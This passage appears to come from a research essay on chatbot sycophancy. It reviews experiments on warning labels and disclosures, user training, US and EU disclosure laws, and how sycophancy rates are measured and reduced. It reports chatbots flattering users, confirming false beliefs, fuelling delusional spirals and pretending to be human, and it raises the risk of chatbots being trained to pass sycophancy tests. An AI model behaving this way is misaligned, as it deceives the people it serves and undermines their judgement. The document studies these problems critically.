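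In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured how much their support for it rose on a 100-point scale.

| What participants saw | Rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the content as AI-generated | 13.1 points |
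| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label failed even though nearly 98 percent of those who saw it remembered it. It gave them almost no new information, since 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. This result agrees with both the banner experiment and the model.

The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take, how it would argue, and that it should hide its goal. Participants who read it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure as a whole, so their results don't show which part mattered. They also selected issues on which chatbots had proved persuasive before.

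### Why warnings may work better against persuasion than flattery

Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against the participant's initial view unless it was close to the middle, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's view. Someone who distrusts a chatbot that argues against her can keep her opinion, and probably has some counterarguments ready. If she distrusts a sycophantic one, she has to give up its support for a view she already holds, and nobody has offered her a reason to change that view.

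A study by Marvel and Ju (2026) also concerns politics. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the study found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions. If so, the subject matter alone can't explain why warnings worked in Orchinik and Rand's study but not for people whose chatbots flattered them.

But opposition to the user's view can't be the whole explanation either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had their chatbot argue for an assigned policy whatever the participant thought of it, and they found no evidence that the disclosure worked less well for people who already supported the policy.

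The wording of a warning may matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner warned that the chatbot "may" agree with a user who is wrong, but its instructions were to treat her as right in every reply. A banner that quoted those instructions would have made it clear that the chatbot's agreement was not evidence. In the model, this would correspond to knowing that the chatbot's sycophancy rate is 1, rather than only that it tends to flatter. But Orchinik and Rand gave some participants a more specific warning, stating which side the chatbot would argue for, and it worked about as well as the general one. The reductions were 3.5 and 3.2 points, with wide margins of error.

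The experiments' results may also differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat 3.7 points on their scale as 0.15 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 25 points. On that scale, Orchinik and Rand's reduction of 2.1 points is about 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.08 and 0.09 by which the flattery warnings lowered people's feeling of being in the right. The conversion is rough because the experiments used different questions and different people, but it shows how similar effects could lead one team to conclude that a warning removed half of a chatbot's influence and another to conclude that it removed none.

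Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small change because they measured opinions both before and after the chat. This also told them roughly how much persuasion a warning could remove. More sensitive measurement can't explain the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure, because that effect, 0.25 standard deviations, is larger than any benefit within the banner experiment's confidence intervals.

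Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but did not clearly weaken its influence, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warnings weakened the chatbot's influence without significantly lowering trust in generative AI as a whole. The two studies measured different kinds of trust, but the comparison is a reason not to judge a warning by how sceptical people say they have become.

### Lessons in using chatbots

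A one-line banner may teach people too little. Marvel and Ju's title, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, refers to a theory from the 1960s that people learn to resist persuasion by meeting a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that people need guided exposure to a chatbot's failures, including its flattery, because knowing facts about those failures isn't enough. Its evidence is a case study of one online course, which can't show whether the method works.

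Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training aimed specifically at flattery in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Their 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by importance for survival in imagined emergencies. Each participant made a first ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o, and submitted a final one. They did this for two emergencies before the training and two after.

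The chatbot repeated some of participants' mistakes. Each additional wrong item in a participant's first ranking was associated with about a quarter of an additional wrong item in the chatbot's recommendation. The more of their own mistakes the chatbot repeated to participants, the worse their final rankings were.

All participants watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, and the other learned strategies against flattery, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. Compared with the general tips, these strategies cut the odds that the chatbot would repeat a wrong item at the same rank by about three quarters. But they did not significantly change how many mistakes the chatbot repeated overall or how accurate people's final rankings were.

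With only 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The group that learned about flattery started with a chatbot that followed the order of its mistakes more closely, so some of its progress on that measure may have been a return to normal. Since both groups watched the video about sycophancy, comparing them can't show whether awareness helped. The comparison does suggest that people can reduce flattery by changing what they type, which the model's warned user never tries.

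General lessons about AI's limits can make people distrust good advice along with bad. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Some of the students had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations, and how to use it well.

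| | Read the text | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the increase in rejecting right answers is statistically significant, but the sample is so small that the text could have reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment to support the idea that a false sense of understanding makes people rely more on AI, but these students, if anything, relied on it less.

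Peters and Scharlau got a similar result with image classification. Urging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an article from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study. Similarly, a user in the model who expects random errors gives contradictions too little weight.

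Puppart and Aru describe three earlier experiments in which other warnings improved people's judgement, though none were about flattery. Bo and colleagues found that reminders to verify an AI's answers made people less likely to accept bad advice and less likely to reject good advice. Morrill and Noetel found the same for a five-minute text. Chiang and Yin reduced people's reliance on bad advice with a short caution that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. This caution told people when to be suspicious, which is more useful than a general warning.

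Practice may help as well. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, where students practised judging a chatbot's answers and revising their questions. Two days later, they and students who hadn't attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the suggested prompts left out important information. After using one of these, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. The workshop students also scored modestly higher on the problems.

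The 116 students were grouped by class rather than randomly assigned as individuals, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also say that recognising flattery was outside the workshop's scope. Still, one secondary finding is relevant to the banner experiment, because students' self-reported attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

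A warning can also influence whether people consult a chatbot at all. Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults without university education, reported in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* Some participants saw a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it about riskier problems averaged 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Their intention to ask about less risky problems did not change. The trial measured only what people said they would do. Still, the advice has a practical advantage over a warning about flattery, because people can follow it without working out which of a chatbot's replies to believe.

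## What disclosure rules require and what they can achieve

The main disclosure laws, California's SB 243 and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, require the least informative kind of warning, a notice that the chatbot is an AI. Such a notice changes nothing in the model, and it had no detectable effect in either of the experiments that tested it. Neither law requires companies to tell users that their chatbots may flatter them. The closest thing to such a rule is a December 2025 letter in which US Attorneys General (2025) demanded on-screen warnings about harmful replies. Two 2026 state laws, California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B, mention flattery, but they restrict it rather than require warnings about it.

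| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What companies must tell users | Limit on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force | That the chatbot is an AI, and may not suit some minors | None |
| AI Act, Article 50, EU | In force since August 2026 | That the chatbot is an AI | None |
| Attorneys general's letter | A demand, not a law | That replies may be harmful, and how the chatbot did in tests for sycophancy | Tests before release, and recall if the problem persists |
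| SB 1119, California | Signed, mostly applies from July 2027 | That the chatbot is an AI (children only) | "Reasonable measures" against excessive flattery of children |
| S9051B, New York | Signed, applies from January 2027 | Nothing | Banned for minors |

### Telling users that the chatbot is an AI

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user. If a reasonable person would mistake such a chatbot for a human, the company must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human. The company must always give this notice to users it knows to be minors. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind those minors of this at least every three hours and tell them to take a break.

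An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required companies to show every user the notice at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. It would also have required them to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. The final law kept the reminders only for minors and dropped the rule about encouraging use.

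SB 1119 now replaces the earlier duties towards minors. From 1 July 2027, children must get notices in language suited to their age, repeated periodically in long conversations. But SB 1119 does not delay the end of the old duties, which on California's usual timetable would be 1 January 2027, so neither set of reminders would apply for six months.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

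Both laws make exceptions for obvious cases, so they may require nothing of the services on which adults have fallen into delusional spirals. People who open ChatGPT know what it is, and nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew without a label.

An AI notice addresses a different danger, which is that a chatbot may pass for a person. The Attorneys General quote one that wrote "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". Someone who believes this doesn't know that they are talking to an AI, which even the unwarned user in the model knows. But a user who knows this and thinks the AI is impartial is in the same position as the unwarned user. The European Commission (2026) presents the Act's transparency rules as a way to make chatbots "more transparent and trustworthy", whereas the warning in the model works by making the user trust the chatbot's agreement less.

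### Warning users about errors and flattery

A coalition of attorneys general sent a letter to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) gives the coalition's size as 42. The letter makes sixteen demands, including one for clear warnings about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" that stay visible on the screen where the user types.

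The letter is about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, where "delusional" means false or misleading. It does not prescribe the wording of the warning, which matters a great deal in the model. A company could try to satisfy the demand by saying that its chatbot can make mistakes, but this might only lead users to discount the chatbot's disagreement as heavily as its agreement. A warning about flattery would be better. The banner experiment tested almost exactly such a warning, which stayed on screen throughout the chat, and found slightly lower trust but no clear change in the chatbot's influence.

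Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran that experiment, cite SB 243 and S9051B as examples of legislators considering warning labels. Neither law requires the kind of label that lowered trust. SB 243 requires only an AI notice, and S9051B as passed contains no label.

Judging by the model, a more useful message than any of these would be something like "This chatbot tends to agree with people. Take its agreement lightly and its disagreement seriously." A user could follow that without estimating a sycophancy rate. None of the label experiments described earlier tested such wording, so whether people would follow it is unknown.

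Another of the letter's demands is that companies promptly notify users who have been exposed to harmful sycophantic replies. This is quite different from a general warning, because it concerns the user's own conversation. Take the earlier example of a user who is 99.2 percent sure after twelve agreements, and whom a general warning would bring down to 60 percent. If the company could tell her that nine particular replies were flattery and the other three were impartial, she would keep the three and drop the nine. Her odds would be 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a belief of 77 percent. If all twelve were flattery, she would be back at 50. (These and the other calculations in this section follow from the definitions of Chandra and colleagues, who do not present them.)

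To send users personal notices about flattery, the company would first have to know which replies were flattery. It can check this more easily than the user can, because it can rerun the conversation with the user stating the opposite opinion and see whether the chatbot changes sides. A personal notice might also work where a banner fails, because a message about the user's own chat is harder to dismiss as meant for somebody else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may not feel relevant to the reader, and note that people act on health risks only when they feel susceptible themselves.

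### Restricting flattery instead

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (S9051B, 2026) forbids twelve kinds of feature, including those that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers almost any AI system that holds a conversation, except tools limited to purposes such as customer service.

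The New York law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who says that the law's vaguer categories raise the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Warned users face the same problem. When a chatbot tells a sixteen-year-old that her essay is good, the praise may be flattery or an accurate judgment.

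The wording of California's SB 1119 is narrower. As reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. Companies face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

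Excessive praise may be the wrong thing to regulate if the concern is false belief. The sycophantic chatbot in the model never praises anyone and only picks or invents claims that support what the user has said. A chatbot could therefore comply fully with this clause and still cause every spiral in the simulation. New York's word "sycophancy" could cover such claims if courts read it broadly.

Both laws are meant for minors, but Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks were adults. Some adults will still benefit, because New York forbids the listed features for any user whose age the company has not checked, and California lets companies give everyone the children's protections instead of working out who is a child. Once an adult has proved her age, however, a chatbot can legally flatter her as much as before.

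Not all companies have opposed such rules. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI backed SB 1119 and said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

### Would it help to publish the sycophancy rate?

The most informative disclosure would be a numerical measure of a chatbot's sycophancy, which none of these laws requires. The attorneys general want companies to commit to releasing the results of safety tests, including tests for sycophancy, before each launch. They also want summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy. These would be a poor guide, because people tend to see a sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and don't complain about flattery they haven't noticed.

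Disclosing the chatbot's exact sycophancy rate, π, would give the user a stronger guarantee than a general warning does. If she knows π, her chance of becoming certain of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99 at every sycophancy rate, but if she has only a warning and must infer π, that limit holds only on average over all rates.

Disclosing π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, would prevent few catastrophic spirals. Among warned users who had to infer π, at most 1.5 percent of conversations spiralled, and knowing π would lower that limit to about 1 percent. Disclosure would do more to help users learn the truth, because a user who knows π can better tell confirmation from flattery.

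All this assumes that the published figure is correct. If it is too low, the user gives the chatbot's agreement too much weight, and a false belief can again sustain itself. The next table shows when that happens to a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood and takes the published figure as exact.

| Published rate | True rate above which a false belief sustains itself |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
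| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 84% |

The first row represents the unwarned user, who in effect believes a published rate of zero. The margin for error shrinks as the published rate rises. A published rate of 50 percent can be nine points too low before the protection fails, and a rate of 80 percent only four.

Beyond that margin, a user who holds on to a figure that is much too low may settle on the falsehood for good, whereas the model's warned user, who has no figure, keeps revising her estimate of π and finds the truth if the conversation goes on long enough. A figure that is too high is safer because it makes the user trust agreement too little and pulls her belief back towards the middle, though she also learns more slowly. If companies publish rates, they should give a range and lean towards the top of it.

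### Could anyone measure it?

In the model, anyone who knows the right answers can easily measure π. A tester states wrong opinions and counts how often the chatbot agrees. If it agrees 70 percent of the time, then 0.4 + 0.6π = 0.7 and π is 0.5. The tester doesn't have the user's difficulty in telling flattery from confirmation, because she knows her opinions are wrong. A real chatbot may agree with a mistake because it would make the same mistake on its own, so she would also have to ask each question without giving an opinion.

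But this works only for questions with known answers. People spiral over private theories of physics, or over whether the world is a simulation, and testers have no answer key for what a chatbot should say three weeks into such a conversation. A rate measured on school science questions may be a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves there.

Published figures for sycophancy differ widely, partly because they measure different things, and none of them is π itself. Chandra and colleagues take their range of 50 to 70 percent from tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, and call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann's 62 percent is a share of the considerations a chatbot raised, and Moore and colleagues' figure of more than 80 percent is a share of messages with markers of sycophancy.

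Even an accurate average rate of flattery could mislead users. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 20 percent of its replies about homework and 80 percent of its replies about personal grievances, and its users divide their time equally between the two. The published rate would be 50 percent. A user who relied on that figure when discussing a grievance would underestimate the flattery, which is far above the 59 percent at which a false belief sustains itself. A user asking about homework would be too distrustful of fairly honest replies. The AI Security Institute found that the rate also depends on how people phrase their messages, so two users with the same question may need different numbers.

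The figure would also go out of date, because a chatbot can flatter more or less from one version to the next, as ChatGPT did with OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o. SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing any substantially modified chatbot, and they could measure sycophancy again then. But it doesn't require them to publish a sycophancy rate. The public will get a general description of each company's safety policy and a high-level summary of its audits, the first of which can be as late as January 2029.

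I think the better argument for publication has little to do with users' inferences.

A sycophancy score can show that one chatbot flatters more than another, even if the score is too rough for users to correct for the flattery. Parents, employers and journalists could use it to compare products, and a company with a bad score would have a reason to improve its chatbot. However, companies would also have a reason to train their chatbots for the test.

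### The case for warnings

Chandra and colleagues call the warning a valuable intervention, and their simulation supports this. At π = 0.5, the warning cuts the rate of catastrophic spirals to a twentieth or less. Real warnings will be much less effective, but they can still be worth having. If a one-line notice made only one in ten unwarned users behave like the model's warned user, the rate at π = 0.5 would fall from about 30 to about 27 percent. That would prevent nearly 30,000 cases of false certainty in a million conversations as demanding as the simulated one.

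The experiments on political persuasion show that a disclosure can work when it tells people something they didn't know, though this may not carry over to flattery.

Warnings also leave the choice with the user. Some people in the interview studies knew that their chatbot flattered them and liked the flattery. An adult who wants encouragement while she writes a novel can read a warning and carry on, whereas a ban would take that choice away from her. Developers can also add a warning immediately, even if they haven't yet managed to remove the chatbot's flattery.

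Disclosure has a small downside. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who had read about ChatGPT's limits rejected more of its correct answers. A vague notice could likewise lead people to reject a chatbot's good advice about a medicine.

### The case against relying on them

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer "a false sense of protection". There is little evidence that users feel this, since the flattery warnings in their experiment made people slightly more wary. Legislators are perhaps more likely to be reassured, because requiring a notice looks like dealing with the problem. California's record is mildly encouraging, because requiring notices did not stop the state from going further, at least for minors. Less than eleven months after SB 243 became law, the state added limits on chatbots' behaviour towards children, in a bill by the same senator.

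A second worry is that warnings shift responsibility to the user, because a company that has told people about flattery can say they knew the risk. The attorneys general instead argue that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks, so a missing warning may itself be illegal. They also list a separate duty not to market defective products and say companies must keep monitoring and correcting harmful outputs after release, so on their view a warning alone would not be enough.

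The new laws offer some protection against shifting responsibility to users. Both Californian laws add their duties to any others, so a company that has given the required notice must still meet its other obligations. New York goes further and voids any contract term that waives liability under its law or moves it to the user in exchange for access. A company could not escape the ban on flattering minors by having them click to accept that the chatbot may flatter them.

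Disclosure could also make chatbots worse, as it led the advisers in the coin-jar experiment to give worse advice. The people who train a chatbot might tolerate more flattery if they felt that users had been told and could look after themselves. Nobody has shown that this happens at AI companies.

In the model, a notice that the chatbot is an AI does not help the user, however often it is repeated. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, so a reminder every three hours would have given him up to a hundred, none with any bearing on whether his formula was real. The people who talk to a chatbot the longest will also see the most reminders, and many of them may be lonely or attached to it. Telling them every few hours that their confidant is not human could distress them without helping them judge what it tells them. That possibility is a reason to test reminders before requiring them,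 though it does not prove that they cause harm. None of the experiments described earlier interrupted a long conversation with a reminder.

A reminder with different content might do better, much as a one-line hint helped Enke's participants. For example, a note that the chatbot had not disagreed for an hour would give the user information she could use. SB 243's advice to take a break may help more than the accompanying notice, because a user who stops for an hour might talk to somebody else.

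## Safeguards that change the chatbot or the conversation

Warnings don't change the chatbot's behaviour. Chandra and colleagues think developers should also tackle sycophancy directly, because in their simulations some extra risk remained even when they warned the user and limited the chatbot to true facts. They don't discuss what happens if developers reduce sycophancy without eliminating it, which is the more likely outcome.

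### Removing only some of the flattery

Cutting a very high sycophancy rate, π, to a middling one would protect unwarned users but, given the shape of the warned user's curve, could slightly raise her risk of false certainty. The table shows what such cuts would do over 100 rounds. Its last three columns describe a user who knows π, because her results are easier to calculate than those of the model's warned user. (These figures and the other worked calculations below follow from the model's definitions, but the paper does not present them.)

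| Sycophancy rate π | Unwarned users who become certain of the falsehood | Users who know π and become certain of the truth | Users who know π and become certain of the falsehood | Impartial replies worth as much as these 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 44% | under 1% | almost none | 10 to 12 |
| 0.4 | about 24% | roughly 40% | about 0.4% | 41 to 44 |
| 0.1 | about 3% | roughly 80% | about 0.7% | 81 to 83 |
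| 0 | at most 0.8% | almost 90% | about 0.7% | 100 |

When the sycophancy rate π is 0.8, a user who knows π rarely becomes certain of the falsehood, mainly because she learns so little. Halving π to 0.4 gives her about four times as much evidence. For each extra user who then becomes certain of the falsehood, about a hundred more become certain of the truth.

The cut is less favorable to the model's warned user, because she has to infer π. But her rate of catastrophic spirals never exceeds 1.5 percent, so the cut can't raise it by more than 1.5 percentage points, while it lowers the rate for unwarned users by about 20 points. Fewer people overall would become certain of the falsehood as long as more than about 7 percent of users behaved like unwarned ones. The real share is probably much higher, given how little the flattery banners changed people's opinions of themselves.

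A partial reduction is therefore worth making, even though it could slightly raise one group's risk. Most of the benefit to unwarned users comes from reducing π to well below 0.4.

### How much current chatbots flatter

The range of 50 to 70 percent for π comes from tests that Fanous and colleagues ran on three models in 2025. These tests are now mainly of historical interest. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) write in *FIGS* that the tests counted any change of answer after a scripted objection as sycophancy, even if the change was justified.

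Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight newer models. In each of 390 scenarios, a second AI played a user who wanted support for a doubtful claim or plan, and adapted its pressure to the chatbot's replies. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. A third AI then judged whether the chatbot had given way to pressure, weighed the evidence unfairly or praised the user too much.

Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 26.2 percent of conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64.4 percent. The rate was 27.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 42.3 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 55.1 percent for GLM 5.3. About a third of the failures were severe.

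These figures count conversations with at least one sycophantic reply, whereas π is a rate per reply, so their similarity to the older range is misleading. If every reply had the same independent chance of being sycophantic, rates of 26.2 and 64.4 percent per conversation would correspond to about 6 and 19 percent per reply. In the model, a false belief can sustain itself in an unwarned user once π passes about 17 percent, so the conversion moves the lower figure from above that threshold to below it.

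Even the converted figures aren't estimates of π. Failures weren't independent, since 94 percent of those the judge cited came after the first reply. Pulipaka and colleagues also designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. Ordinary conversations should produce less sycophancy, but one that has already gone on for weeks might produce more.

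### Why one chatbot can have several rates

In the model, π is a fixed property of the chatbot, but real chatbots don't seem to have a fixed π. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models to judge short moral stories. A simulated user then replied in various ways, such as stating the opposite opinion or only questioning the answer. To measure the reply's effect, they compared each result with a repeat of the same conversation without the reply.

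The models that gave way most to an opinion were not the ones that gave way most to a challenge. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show what this means in practice:

| | Extra changes of answer after an opposing opinion | Extra changes after a mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |
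| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |

Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's results, Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 when the user only questioned an answer, but more sycophantic when she stated an opinion. The second case is closer to the MIT model, in which the user always states an opinion.

The rate also depends on how certain the model is. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was least certain, an opposing opinion raised its rate of changing its answer by 91.7 points. A user with a theory that nobody else has examined may be asking about such a case. If so, an average over easier questions would greatly understate the flattery she receives.

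A prompt's tone can affect sycophancy as much as its subject. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement in 93 percent of cases with a casual prompt, 5 percent with a neutral one and 2 percent with one framed for an expert, so a company could truthfully publish any of these figures.

A test that only counts how often a chatbot changes its answer also penalises a chatbot that was wrong and then accepted the user's right answer. A tester would have to exclude such corrections to estimate π.

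### What a less agreeable chatbot may lose

Developers can cut sycophancy substantially just by changing a chatbot's standing instructions. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic. But the chatbots also became worse at acknowledging what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. The researchers used a separate set of 110 scenarios to measure how often the chatbots ignored or distorted what users had said, or overrode their choices.

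| | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first | Accuracy with warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, dismissive | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, dismissive | 0.9% | 15.5% | at most 0.9% |

The last column shows that much of the coldness is avoidable. But Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted those instructions by hand to do well on their own test, so the results may be worse elsewhere. A cold chatbot could also fail the people most at risk if they left it for a more flattering one, and accuracy scores would not show this.

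A second drawback is that a chatbot that has learned to resist pressure from users may also reject their good evidence. If a parent reports that an allergy test came back negative, the chatbot should change its advice. The MIT model can't represent this problem because its user never supplies any facts.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026) tested how four small open-weight models respond to pressure and to evidence. After a model answered a question, the researchers either insisted on a wrong answer without evidence or showed the model a reference note supporting the right one. They then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure.

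The worst case was Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking test. Training lowered the share of correct answers it abandoned by 32.9 percentage points. But it also lowered the share of wrong answers the model corrected when shown the evidence, by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the evidence as her own view. Developers could therefore report a large drop in sycophancy even though their chatbot had become much worse at correcting its mistakes.

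The training didn't always have this drawback. On a test about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training made Llama 3.1 better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained it on both skills together, the large loss on the fact-checking test disappeared and most of the gain against pressure remained. The combined training worked less well for some other models.

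Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers that contradicted the models' own. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus therefore looks far less sycophantic, but it also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, while Sonnet adopted 98 percent.

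Opus may have been more confident in its first answers. To check for a more general link, Shapira and colleagues told individual models not to be sycophantic. The more this instruction reduced a model's deference to users, the more it tended to reduce the model's deference to trustworthy sources.

There is evidence that better reasoning can separate sycophancy from self-correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the two rise and fall together when a model has to cut its reasoning short, but not when it has room to finish, and that self-correction then becomes the larger effect. In Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations, no model failed the rule about updating on new evidence, even when instructed to put accuracy first. The risk of making a model stubborn is therefore a good reason to test for stubbornness, but a weak reason to leave sycophancy alone.

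### Asking without giving an opinion

A user can also guard against sycophancy by keeping her opinion to herself. If the model's user asked "Are vaccines safe?" without hinting at her own view, the chatbot would have no opinion to support and would presumably have to reply impartially.

If an unwarned user never revealed her view, her risk of false certainty at π = 0.5 would fall from about 30 percent to the impartial baseline of at most 0.8 percent. Asking neutrally only some of the time would help less. If she were already nearly certain of a falsehood, she would have to ask neutrally in more than two-thirds of rounds to stop the belief from sustaining itself.

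A warned user would know that a reply to a neutral question couldn't be flattery. She would no longer need to know π, and could give the reply full weight whether or not it supported her private opinion.

AISI, the British AI Security Institute, tested the idea on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements. Some simply asserted a claim, while others began "I believe" or "I am convinced". Two AI graders scored the replies for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults.

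Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain. They were also higher when the claim was presented as the speaker's own ("I believe") than when it was attributed to "the user".

Part of the gap follows from how the graders defined sycophancy, because a reply can't agree excessively with an opinion nobody has given. The questions also had no clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that asking produced more accurate replies. But it does support the model's assumption that sycophancy requires an opinion to agree with.

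Developers could turn users' statements into questions automatically. AISI instructed chatbots to rephrase each statement as a question before answering it, and compared this with an instruction not to be sycophantic. In its statistical analysis, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, replies to statements scored 1.13 with neither instruction, 0.51 when the chatbot was told not to be sycophantic, and 0.16 when it was told to rephrase the statement. The score fell to −0.55 when a separate model did the rephrasing and the chatbot received only the question.

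Unlike advising users to rephrase their prompts, having the developer do it doesn't depend on users remembering. In the training experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues, people who learned to leave their assumptions out of their prompts did not significantly improve their final answers.

The main limitation is that AISI tested single messages. In a long conversation, the chatbot has usually seen the user's opinion many times, so phrasing the latest message as a question no longer hides it. When Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, rephrasing his latest message would have left his earlier ones in the conversation. He might have done better to put a neutral question to a chatbot that had not seen that conversation, which is closer to what he eventually did with Gemini.

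### Restoring an earlier belief

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a program that monitors the whole conversation and intervenes when a spiral seems to be starting. They tested it on simulated users with π = 0.9. They used 50-round conversations and counted a spiral when confidence in the false answer passed 90 percent, so their rates are not comparable with those of Chandra and colleagues.

The program tracks how certain the user is and how quickly her certainty is growing. While her belief is moderate and fairly stable, the program saves copies of it. If she becomes certain too quickly, the program pulls her belief 30 percent of the way back towards indifference. If she repeatedly resists, the program classifies her as seeking validation and restores a saved belief.

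Without the program, 53.6 percent of users spiralled. Pulling beliefs back reduced this to 16.6 percent, and adding the saved versions reduced it to 9.0 percent. The average user still ended up with a definite leaning, so the program also passed Beaumaster and Schrater's test for whether users can still learn.

A simulated belief is a number that the program can overwrite, unlike a person's belief. A company could delete a conversation or restart the chatbot, but the user would remember what the chatbot had told her and might resent the interruption. The company would first have to guess from her messages how certain she was, then persuade her to change her mind. The simulation assumes that this persuasion succeeds.

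The program may also need to be told which belief is the delusion. Beaumaster and Schrater's formula for the alarm measures rising confidence in the answer they count as false. A real company wouldn't always know which answer was false. If it watched for growing certainty in either direction, it would sometimes interrupt people who were becoming sure of the truth.

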